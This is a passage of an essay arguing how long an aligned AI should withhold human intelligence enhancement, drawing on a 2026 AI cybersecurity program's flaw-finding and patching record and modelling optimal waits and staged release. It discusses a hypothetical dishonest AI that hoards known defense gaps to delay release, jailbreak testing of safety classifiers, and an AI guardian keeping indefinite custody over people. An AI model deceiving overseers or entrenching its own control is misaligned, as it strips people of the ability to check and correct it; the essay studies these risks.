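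In August the company began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but customers could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this arrangement is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a patch cannot steer the model toward an attack. Since October, security teams have also been able to apply for one of three levels of direct access. Anthropic says independent researchers and people who maintain open-source software can apply for the level called Defense Access.

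This gives the AI companies considerable power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models as well. If firms compete to get a better tool a few months early, organizations would compete even harder to be among the first whose staff gained 40 IQ points.

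### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, though many of the first partners had been using the restricted model for several weeks before the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from saying that no safeguards were good enough to releasing a public version. Defenders still kept their advantage in hacking after the release, because in Anthropic's tests Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on attack tasks. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would reliably defeat the safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

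The advantage therefore lasts until someone defeats the safeguards or releases a comparable model without them. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If so, the first partners would have had a head start of 8 to 14 months from the April announcement, and those who joined in June would have had 6 to 12. The advantage would end permanently if the rival model were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the leading closed ones.

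This ability is no longer limited to Anthropic's restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, when its safeguards were removed. Mythos 5.1, an earlier restricted model, scored 61.7 percent. Only the safeguards on Opus 5.5 keep the public from using this ability.

Defenders may have had less of a head start than Anthropic believed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may have had equally good tools all along, and the program was little test of a head start. Anthropic cites outside results that could answer him. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep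 attacks, and Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in one version of its Firefox browser as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The first result is decent evidence of a lead. The second compares only Anthropic's own models, so it doesn't show what a rival's model would have found.

### How many flaws were fixed

Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the first progress report in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners keep information about their own code private, so the best figures on repairs come from Anthropic's separate search of open-source software.

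In that search, Claude first lists possible flaws. An outside security firm tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the people who maintain the program, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask to receive findings without this check. Maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. Openwall (2026) quotes the totals Anthropic published in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

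| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

During those 164 days, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and patched flaws by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate is rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates before the November count. Some of the remaining reports are probably mistaken, and Anthropic does not hear about every patch.

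Claude has found many more candidate flaws than Anthropic has reported. It had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws. In an earlier tally, VulnCheck, which tracks the project from outside, counted 202 repairs among 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent. That rate understates how well maintainers respond, since they cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about.

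Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. The company had answered the first point in May, saying that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and that it was still early. That explanation no longer holds. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, only about 39 percent of those flaws would have been patched by November, unless many of the reports were duplicates. Anthropic has done better on releasing details. It publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the flaw but will let outsiders confirm later what the company knew and when. It has also released details of some repaired flaws. Releasing everything at once would give attackers a list of thousands of flaws they could still exploit.

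Organizations that could change their own code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a weaker, publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. So companies with the staff and authority to make repairs fixed more flaws using a weaker model than overworked volunteers fixed using a stronger model's findings.

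A government that enhanced only its analysts would probably also identify more dangers but fix only about as many as before. Anthropic has begun to support the later stages with a $35 million credit fund for open-source security, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to write patches as well as find vulnerabilities.

### Organizations that install repairs late

A patch protects people only once they install it, and Anthropic's count doesn't track what happens after maintainers release one. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe a large class of "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires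 a second proof of identity besides a password.

Such neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Murphy and Stone argue that there have been more vulnerable targets than skilled people to attack them, so a small firm with little worth stealing could expect to be left alone. AI does much of the work that used to require those people. Once an attack costs almost nothing, even a poor target is worth attacking, and small firms can no longer expect to be left alone.

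Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growing investment on both sides eventually favors the defender, but Murphy and Stone observe that this holds only if defenders actually invest. Large technology companies may invest enough to gain that advantage while thousands of smaller organizations, including some that run essential services, never come close.

Faster repair can even make matters worse for organizations that are slow to install updates, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Google has reported that criminals now use language models to work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). A company that installs updates every three months leaves each flaw open for an average of 45 days after the patch is released. It might have avoided an attack when attackers needed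 weeks to write one, but it is much less likely to if they need a day.

Giving these organizations a better model would not help much by itself. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that smaller organizations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented defenders. State and local governments control much of the critical infrastructure in the United States. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic has committed up to $15 million to help such governments. Split evenly among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, that would give each about $165.

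Security products that run a powerful model in the background are more promising, because a hospital can benefit from one without hiring an expert to operate it, though somebody still has to install what it recommends. Three security organizations quoted by CyberScoop said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI in the near term.

### Repairs that cause outages

Organizations that patch quickly run a different risk, which is that systems can fail to restart afterward. In October 2026, an alert urged organizations to patch serious flaws that AI had recently helped find in PHP, a programming language behind websites around the world. On November 17, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox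 News that after the PHP patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this was what had happened at the agency.

The outage was one of several that month. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase and Apple had problems the following week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack in any of these cases.

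The evidence that hurried repairs caused these outages is uneven. Only the National Security Agency's outage has a senior official on record attributing it to patches for flaws that AI helped to find. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks had drawn the same connection, but JPMorgan itself spoke only of a software bug. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its failure, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that Microsoft did not say what the fix was for.

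In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, former security officials interviewed by DiMolfetta (2026) warn that pressure to repair flaws quickly makes downtime more likely. Testing a patch for another week lowers that risk but gives attackers another week to exploit the flaw. Defenders with a long head start have time to test because few attackers yet know about the flaw. Those with a short head start must risk either an outage or an attack. In one well-documented case, an agency with some of the best computer specialists in the world faced this choice and apparently chose badly or was unlucky.

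### What carries over to people

These figures don't measure how many attacks the programs prevented, because nobody ran a comparison and attacks that never happen can't be counted directly. The programs do show how a head start works in practice, and some of the lessons would apply to human enhancement better than others.

Anthropic has far more control over its models than anyone would have over an enhanced person. It keeps records of use for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Access can also end overnight. Shortly after the June launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access didn't return for some weeks. An agency could record what its enhanced staff did on their computers, but not what they worked out in their heads, and no order could suspend their enhancement unless it came from something like a drug that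 wears off. This is mostly a reason for caution about enhancing staff, but enhanced defenders would have kept their ability under an order like the one in June, which cut off defenders along with everyone else.

The compromise behind Fable would also be impossible with human enhancement. Anthropic could give the public a very capable model only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview because classifiers can block hacking while allowing most other subjects. No treatment could make people better at reasoning about everything except weapons. Making people wait for enhancement would therefore deprive them of much more than making them wait for Mythos, since they would get none of the benefits in the meantime.

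The part of the cyber example that best transfers to human enhancement is supplying repairs without supplying the model that makes them. An AI could design vaccines, filters and safer software for unenhanced people, just as Mythos suggests patches to customers who cannot instruct it. That weakens the case for enhancing defensive institutions at all. The remaining argument for enhancing them is that human judgment is scarce, since a person must still approve every patch that Claude Security suggests, and a backlog of open-source reports is waiting for human reviewers. Enhanced reviewers could work faster, but so could the AI if people trusted it to approve its own work. Whether they should trust it is hard to say when they cannot confirm that it is aligned.

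Enhanced defenders may have more time before rivals catch up. A rival can match an AI model in months, but enhancement would spread far more slowly if it involved embryos or surgery rather than a pill. A five-year head start would be long enough to clear the open-source reports at the recent pace, but new reports would keep arriving, partly because each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78 percent and Mythos 5.2 found 90 percent. Enhancement would also keep producing new reports if the AI kept finding stronger treatments.

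Software is also easier to repair than buildings or bodies. Once maintainers have written a patch, they can send it to a billion devices for almost nothing, and an engineer can usually remove it if it fails. Air filters have to be physically delivered, and a vaccine can't be removed once someone has received it. If defenders of software have patched only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, we should not expect defenders of buildings and bodies to finish in the same time. But the open-source backlog is mainly a warning about defenses designed for specific attacks. It applies much less to air filters, which don't have to be redesigned for every new virus.

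## Deciding when the defenses are good enough

Software defenders keep finding more flaws than they can fix, so anyone who wants to build defenses first has to say how much defense is enough. A release condition is a test, set in advance, that the defenses must pass before the AI offers enhancement to the general public.

AI companies have made similar promises about their own models. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a company must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. The company has to hold back until it has those protections, but it doesn't have to release anything once it does. A commitment on enhancement should require the AI both to wait until the defenses pass and to offer enhancement once they do. Without the second requirement, the AI could keep finding reasons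 to wait.

A clear condition also gives people a reason to meet it quickly. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim of setting conditions for AI companies was to make them work urgently on the protections they would need. Similarly, a government whose voters wanted enhancement would have a strong reason to get air filters installed.

### Tests that the defenses could fail

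People could check conditions like these, in which the numbers are only examples:

- Testers secretly put harmless synthetic DNA into sewers, in the amount that one infected person in 10,000 would produce. The monitoring network, which doesn't know the sequence, must raise the alarm within three days in 95 of 100 trials.
- Without warning, organizers send laboratories the genome of an unfamiliar but harmless virus. A vaccine for it must reach 1,000 randomly chosen clinics within 100 days.
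- Inspectors spray harmless bacteria in randomly chosen schools, offices and stations. The equipment there must remove or kill 90 percent of them within 20 minutes.
- Undercover buyers try to order parts of a dangerous genome, and DNA suppliers must refuse 99 of 100 orders. This would be easier to enforce if a few closely monitored companies made all synthetic DNA, as Bostrom suggested in 2019.
- Independent attackers get the full plans of a region's power and water systems and six months to shut them down. Utilities must restore service within a day every time.

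A vaccine exercise can show that factories and clinics work, but not that the vaccine prevents disease, since nobody is catching the virus. Long exercises also cannot confirm very low failure rates. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers need 299 successes in a row. They could test that many sewage samples, but could not run that many 100-day exercises.

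A more serious limit is the ability of the testers. If a team of ordinary people fails to black out a city, we learn little about what attackers with 30 more IQ points could do. The AI could play the attacker, but then it would be testing its own work. A small group of enhanced testers would solve much of this problem. The need for such testers may be the best reason to enhance some defenders first, and meeting it would require enhancing far fewer people than enhancing whole agencies would.

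### Why perfect safety cannot be the condition

Nobody could ever know that the defenses are safe against every possible attack, even though a cautious person might want the AI to wait until they are. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but the absence of one may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. Herley used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't prove that the password was safe or refute the claim that a longer one is necessary.

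The list of required defenses can therefore only grow. Analysts can add a defense whenever they imagine a new attack, but they can't remove one, because no observation can show that it is unnecessary. Smarter analysts would imagine more attacks, so the list would grow faster after the first people were enhanced. Herley also warns that if people treat every helpful measure as essential, no system may be able to satisfy them all. For example, a utility cannot install every software patch within a day and also test each one for a week first.

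Even a mathematical proof of security rests on assumptions, so a release condition must specify the kinds of attack it covers, the performance it requires and the testing period. It will leave out some attacks that could happen.

People could still update the condition as they learned more. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. For enhancement, the rule might be that people can tighten the condition only in response to a demonstrated attack, not an imagined one. Nobody could safely demonstrate a pandemic, but testers could demonstrate separate steps, such as getting harmless particles past a building's filters. The rule would make it possible to finish the defenses, but it would sometimes exclude a real danger that nobody could demonstrate, and some people will think that risk is too high.

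### How long to wait

How strict should the conditions be? A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that enhancing everyone today would carry a one-time risk r of catastrophe, and that defenses reduce this risk at a steady rate k. After T years, the risk is r × exp(−kT). Suppose also that each year without enhancement has a cost h, measured on the same scale. If h is 0.2 percent, a year's delay is as bad as a 0.2 percent chance of the catastrophe. The total cost of waiting T years is:

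r × exp(−kT) + hT

Waiting longer makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when a little more delay would cost exactly as much as it saved:

T = ln(kr ÷ h) ÷ k

If r is 10 percent and k is 0.3, the risk falls by 26 percent a year. When h is 0.2 percent, the best wait is 9 years, which lowers the total expected loss from 10 percent to about 2.5 percent. When h is 1 percent, the best wait is under 4 years. If h is greater than kr, which is 3 percent in this example, the AI should not wait at all, because the defenses would improve too slowly to make up for the delay.

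| Fall in risk each year | Best wait if h is 0.2 percent | Best wait if h is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (k = 0.03) | 13.5 years | None |
| 10 percent (k = 0.1) | 16 years | None |
| 26 percent (k = 0.3) | 9 years | 3.7 years |
| 63 percent (k = 1) | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

The wait is short when progress is fast, because the defenses are soon good enough, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom (2026) found the same pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which models how long to delay launching an AI far more capable than people. With r at 10 percent and h at 0.2 percent, no rate of progress would justify waiting more than about 18 years.

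Avoiding a very short or very long wait matters more than choosing the exact date. With k at 0.3 and h at 0.2 percent, any wait between 6 and 12 years keeps the total loss below 2.9 percent. Waiting 50 years brings the loss to 10 percent, as bad as not waiting at all.

At the best moment, the remaining risk equals h ÷ k, whatever the risk was at the start. That is 0.67 percent if h is 0.2 percent, and 3.3 percent if h is 1 percent. The AI should therefore aim for a level of risk rather than a date, as a release condition does. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) reaches a similar result for launching a powerful AI. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and humanity faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the acceptable launch risk is about 1 percent.

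Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival would accept more risk than is best for humanity. Better defenses can then backfire by prompting that government to enhance its people too soon. Suppose most of the world would wait until the risk fell to 0.67 percent, but a frightened government would go ahead at 3.3 percent. If the AI's work lowered the risk from 5 percent to 3 percent, that government would proceed, and everyone would face a 3 percent risk that most people had wanted to reduce further.

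Progress on defenses will not really be steady, so the more general rule is to keep waiting as long as another year would reduce the risk by more than h. But that rule is based only on the next year's progress, and a disappointing first year is not always a reason to stop waiting. For example, filters may barely slow an epidemic when they are in a tenth of a city's buildings but could stop it once they are in most of them.

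Defenses might also be unable to remove part of the risk. If 4 of the 10 percentage points would remain however long people waited, the best wait falls from 9 years to about 7, because waiting would remove less risk. The remaining 4 points are a reason to consider never enhancing anyone, not to wait longer. But at 0.2 percent a year, the loss from going without enhancement would match that remaining risk within 20 years.

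### What a year of delay costs

Deaths are the easiest part of h to count. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. If enhanced scientists could eventually prevent a quarter of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 15.5 million more deaths. This estimate would change little if cures took ten years to develop, because delaying enhancement by a year would still delay the cures by a year.

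To convert this into h, we have to assume how bad the catastrophe would be. If it would kill everyone, 15.5 million deaths are equivalent to a 0.2 percent chance of it, and the best wait is about 9 years. If it would kill 15 percent of humanity, they are equivalent to a 1.3 percent chance, and the best wait is under 3 years. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations, would choose a much smaller h. But cutting h twentyfold, to 0.01 percent, lengthens the wait only to 19 years.

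The term h includes only the deaths that enhanced people would prevent in addition to those the AI could prevent without them. An AI able to make people much smarter could presumably do much medical research itself, leaving less for enhanced scientists to add. The same applies to other catastrophes that smarter people might avert, such as a nuclear war or a natural pandemic. If enhanced people would reduce the annual chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points more than the AI could alone, that adds 0.05 percentage points to h.

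This is why the calculations that favor the shortest waits don't transfer well to enhancement. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. He assumes that a successful AI launch would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. With the same 10 percent risk and rate of progress as in the example above, the best wait under his formula is just under a year. But in the case considered here, the AI already exists, and people can benefit from its medicine without being enhanced.

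Bostrom's calculation has also drawn strong criticism. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as a case for haste anyway. Bostrom replied that he had deliberately examined only one part of ethics, the interests of people who already exist, and would not necessarily endorse the conclusion overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of that objection concerns AI that might not be aligned, so it is weaker when applied to enhancement by an aligned AI.

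Lost freedom is much harder to measure. The AI would refuse billions of competent adults something that nearly all of them would use harmlessly. A survey could ask people how much extra risk they would accept to be offered enhancement a year sooner, but even sincere answers cannot settle the matter, because accepting the risk also affects everyone else's safety.

People would also disagree about h because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose, generously, that enhancement would quickly save anyone who was about to die. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year would not want to wait at all. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance is about 0.07 percent, would want to wait more than 12 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors acting sooner, since the old, sick and poor gain most from change and are least able to wait. Whoever sets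 the condition therefore also decides whose interests count for more.

### Taking the AI's word for it

In practice, the AI would probably have to supply most of the estimates, because it would know more than anyone about future weapons. People less capable than the AI could not easily check its account. If Anyone Builds It compares people judging whether a powerful AI is safe to alchemists, who were reliably fooled about their ability to make gold because they couldn't tell real understanding from what merely felt like it. People would be no better at judging an AI's warning about a weapon that nobody had yet invented.

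If honest and dishonest AIs are equally likely to say "not yet", we can't tell from that answer which kind we have. The AI could point to a real gap in the defenses, but a dishonest AI could save up real gaps and reveal one each time the wait was about to end. It would help if the AI had to publish, on the first day, a fingerprint of every gap it knew about, as Anthropic does with unpatched software flaws. People could then check whether a gap revealed years later had been on the original list, though not whether that list had been complete.

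People need targets agreed in advance to know which delays should make them more suspicious that the AI is dishonest. Suppose they start with a 10 percent suspicion, and that an honest AI would miss each target one time in four while a dishonest one would always miss it. Their suspicion should rise to 31 percent after one missed target, 64 percent after two, and 88 percent after three. The evidence would be weaker if a single hard problem caused all three failures.

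### Promises, inspectors and deadlines

A promise is weak if whoever made it can change it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its models, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, based on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the new version dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The company thought that, given its competitors, following that principle blindly would not make the world safer.

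GovAI considers it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An AI withholding enhancement would face the same pressure to weaken its release condition if a rival were about to offer enhancement. Enhanced officials who wanted to keep their advantage would also press it to wait too long. So neither the AI nor the agencies should be able to change the condition alone. People should also agree on it early, because nobody has an advantage to protect until somebody has been enhanced. Forethought similarly argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before AI transforms the world.

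Outside testing can partly make up for people's inability to follow the AI's reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a section on external review that covers the choice of reviewers and their access. Reviewers of physical defenses wouldn't have to be as clever as the AI, because an inspector can measure whether a filter removes particles without knowing how the AI designed it. The same inspector could hardly check a claim that some unknown weapon was five years away. Defenses that don't depend on predicting attacks are therefore also the easiest for ordinary people to verify.

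In one of Bostrom's models, decision-makers test an AI of unknown danger each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. The best plan is to launch earlier if the tests go well and later if they go badly, rather than on a fixed date. But the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. If the risk stayed at 20 percent, the AI would still pass ten tests in a row 11 percent of the time.

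A deadline is the only remedy that guarantees an end to the wait. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. People feel immediate dangers more strongly than distant ones, so each time the date arrives they may prefer to wait a little longer. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they will always have less reason to hurry than the old and the sick. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but that such delay becomes more likely if one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. An AI with a monopoly on enhancement would be such an actor.

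A deadline can also force a bad decision. Forethought quotes Robert F. Kennedy's belief that American leaders would have taken a much riskier course during the Cuban missile crisis if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. For enhancement, the deadline could shift the burden of proof. Before the deadline, the AI would withhold enhancement until the defenses passed. Afterward, it would offer enhancement unless testers had demonstrated a specific danger and an independent body had voted for an extension of, say, one year. In the example with a best wait of 9 years, a 12-year deadline would leave time for setbacks with little added downside.

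### Enhancing in stages

The AI doesn't have to give everyone the full gain at once. It could offer 10 IQ points, pause, and offer more if the defenses held. Suppose, as before, that one in a million people able to carry out the attack that requires an IQ of 160 would do so. A 10-point gain for everyone would raise the expected number of people able and willing to carry it out from 0.25 to 3.4. A second 10-point gain would raise it to 31 and a third to 182, so more than four-fifths of the total increase would come from the last 10 points.

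If the danger rises with the number of able attackers and each 10 points brings a third of the benefit, the waiting formula applies to each stage separately. The total risk is again 10 percent, with k at 0.3 and h at 0.2 percent.

| Total gain | Expected able attackers | Share of added danger from this stage | Best time to offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3.4 | 2 percent | Immediately |
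| 20 points | 31 | 15 percent | After 6 years |
| 30 points | 182 | 83 percent | After 12 years |

This schedule lowers the total loss to about 1.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for enhancing everyone fully after 9 years. People would get some benefit at once and wait longest for the most dangerous part. But if the attack takes an IQ of only 145, more of the danger comes early, and the first stage should wait about three years.

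Enhancing one group at a time would also limit the danger. If the AI gave the full 30 points to a random 1 percent of the public, there would be about two able attackers. A lottery would be fairer than choosing favorites, and the winners could help test the defenses before everyone else was enhanced.

A pause without attacks would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose each able attacker has a 5 percent chance of making an attempt in any year. If there are two, there is a 60 percent chance that neither makes an attempt in five years. After full release, there would be about nine attempts a year. The AI should therefore use the pauses to have enhanced testers attack the defenses and to look for failed plots or thefts of dangerous materials, rather than wait to see whether a disaster happens.

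Staging also requires the AI to keep control of the later stages. If one dose of a drug gave the first 10 points and three doses gave 30, people could save or buy extra doses. With engineered embryos, each stage would take a generation.

### An AI that stays on guard

The waiting model treated the danger as a single event, but enhanced attackers would remain a danger every year after release. The model can allow for this if the defenses keep improving. A yearly risk that starts at 3 percent and shrinks at the same rate as before adds up to 10 percent over time, so the best wait is still 9 years. If the AI instead stopped defending people on the day it released enhancement, and the yearly risk stayed at that day's level for the next 50 years, the best wait would double to 18 years. An AI that keeps defending people after release can therefore allow enhancement much sooner.

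How well the AI could guard them would depend on how far ahead of attackers it remained. If the AI finds flaws 100 times as fast as an attacker does, the attacker finds a given flaw first about 1 percent of the time. If enhancement makes attackers ten times faster, their share rises to 9 percent. If they become as fast as the AI, it reaches 50 percent, although the AI could still run many copies of itself and would have enhanced people helping it. An AI that kept improving could preserve its lead, but then people would never become able to check its reasoning.

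Goertzel (2011) proposed a guardian of this kind in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a better and more powerful AI, and would have to hand over control to such an AI within 200 years. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.

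The proposal fits badly with strong enhancement. To explain how the guardian would notice a threat, Goertzel compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That comparison fails if enhancement is about to make people as intelligent as the guardian. The guardian would also have instructions to stop any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and it might treat human enhancement as such a technology.

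Goertzel does not want a permanent restraint on technology, but a Nanny AI's promise to leave after 200 years would be hard to enforce. Richard Kennaway, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that temporary emergency measures are a familiar trap in politics. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* notes that such an AI might end the delay at a set time, when certain conditions were met, or never.

Whether safety requires the AI to keep custody forever depends on what the defenses need from it. People can maintain air filters and grain stores themselves, and could buy vaccine designs from several competing AIs. But if safety depended on the AI watching everyone or outthinking each new attacker, there would be no obvious time for it to stop. A release condition could check for this dependence by requiring each region's defenses to pass tests for a year without the AI's help. Regions could take turns so that a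 failure would expose only one of them.

Some philosophers would object to custody even if the AI never misused it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which you are unfree if somebody can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do. Sparrow writes, "The pets of kind owners are still pets." On this account, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. They could not overthrow a superintelligent AI. People who knew it controlled their safety would also have a strong reason to flatter it.

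Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that some domination is acceptable if it is for the right reasons. Luck imagines that humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its comfort. A future in which an AI could stop these attacks seems better than one in which it couldn't, even though people would be less free. Luck therefore wants people to have as much freedom as possible while still preventing serious wrongs, and points out that parents have similar power over their children.

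Luck's argument is persuasive about stopping a mass murderer but less so about keeping everyone else from becoming smarter, because good parents want their children to grow up and manage without them. It also requires an AI that would interfere only for the right reasons. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be like that, and in this case people may be unable to find out. Sparrow's objection applies to the waiting period as well as to permanent custody. Enhancement might eventually allow people to challenge the AI's decisions, so a long delay would prolong the inequality that Sparrow fears.

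Nobody can consent to custody on behalf of the whole world. A majority vote would bind people who voted against it and children not yet born, who could not vote. If an AI relied on what fully informed people would approve, it would be substituting its own judgment for their actual answer. The most defensible arrangement would give the AI limited powers for a fixed term, perhaps ten years, and end them unless a large majority in most countries voted to renew them. Several independent groups would need a reliable way to cut off those powers if the AI ignored the result.

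Staged enhancement would make such votes more meaningful. After gaining 10 IQ points, people could judge the AI's reasons for delay somewhat better and reconsider the terms they had accepted when they understood less.
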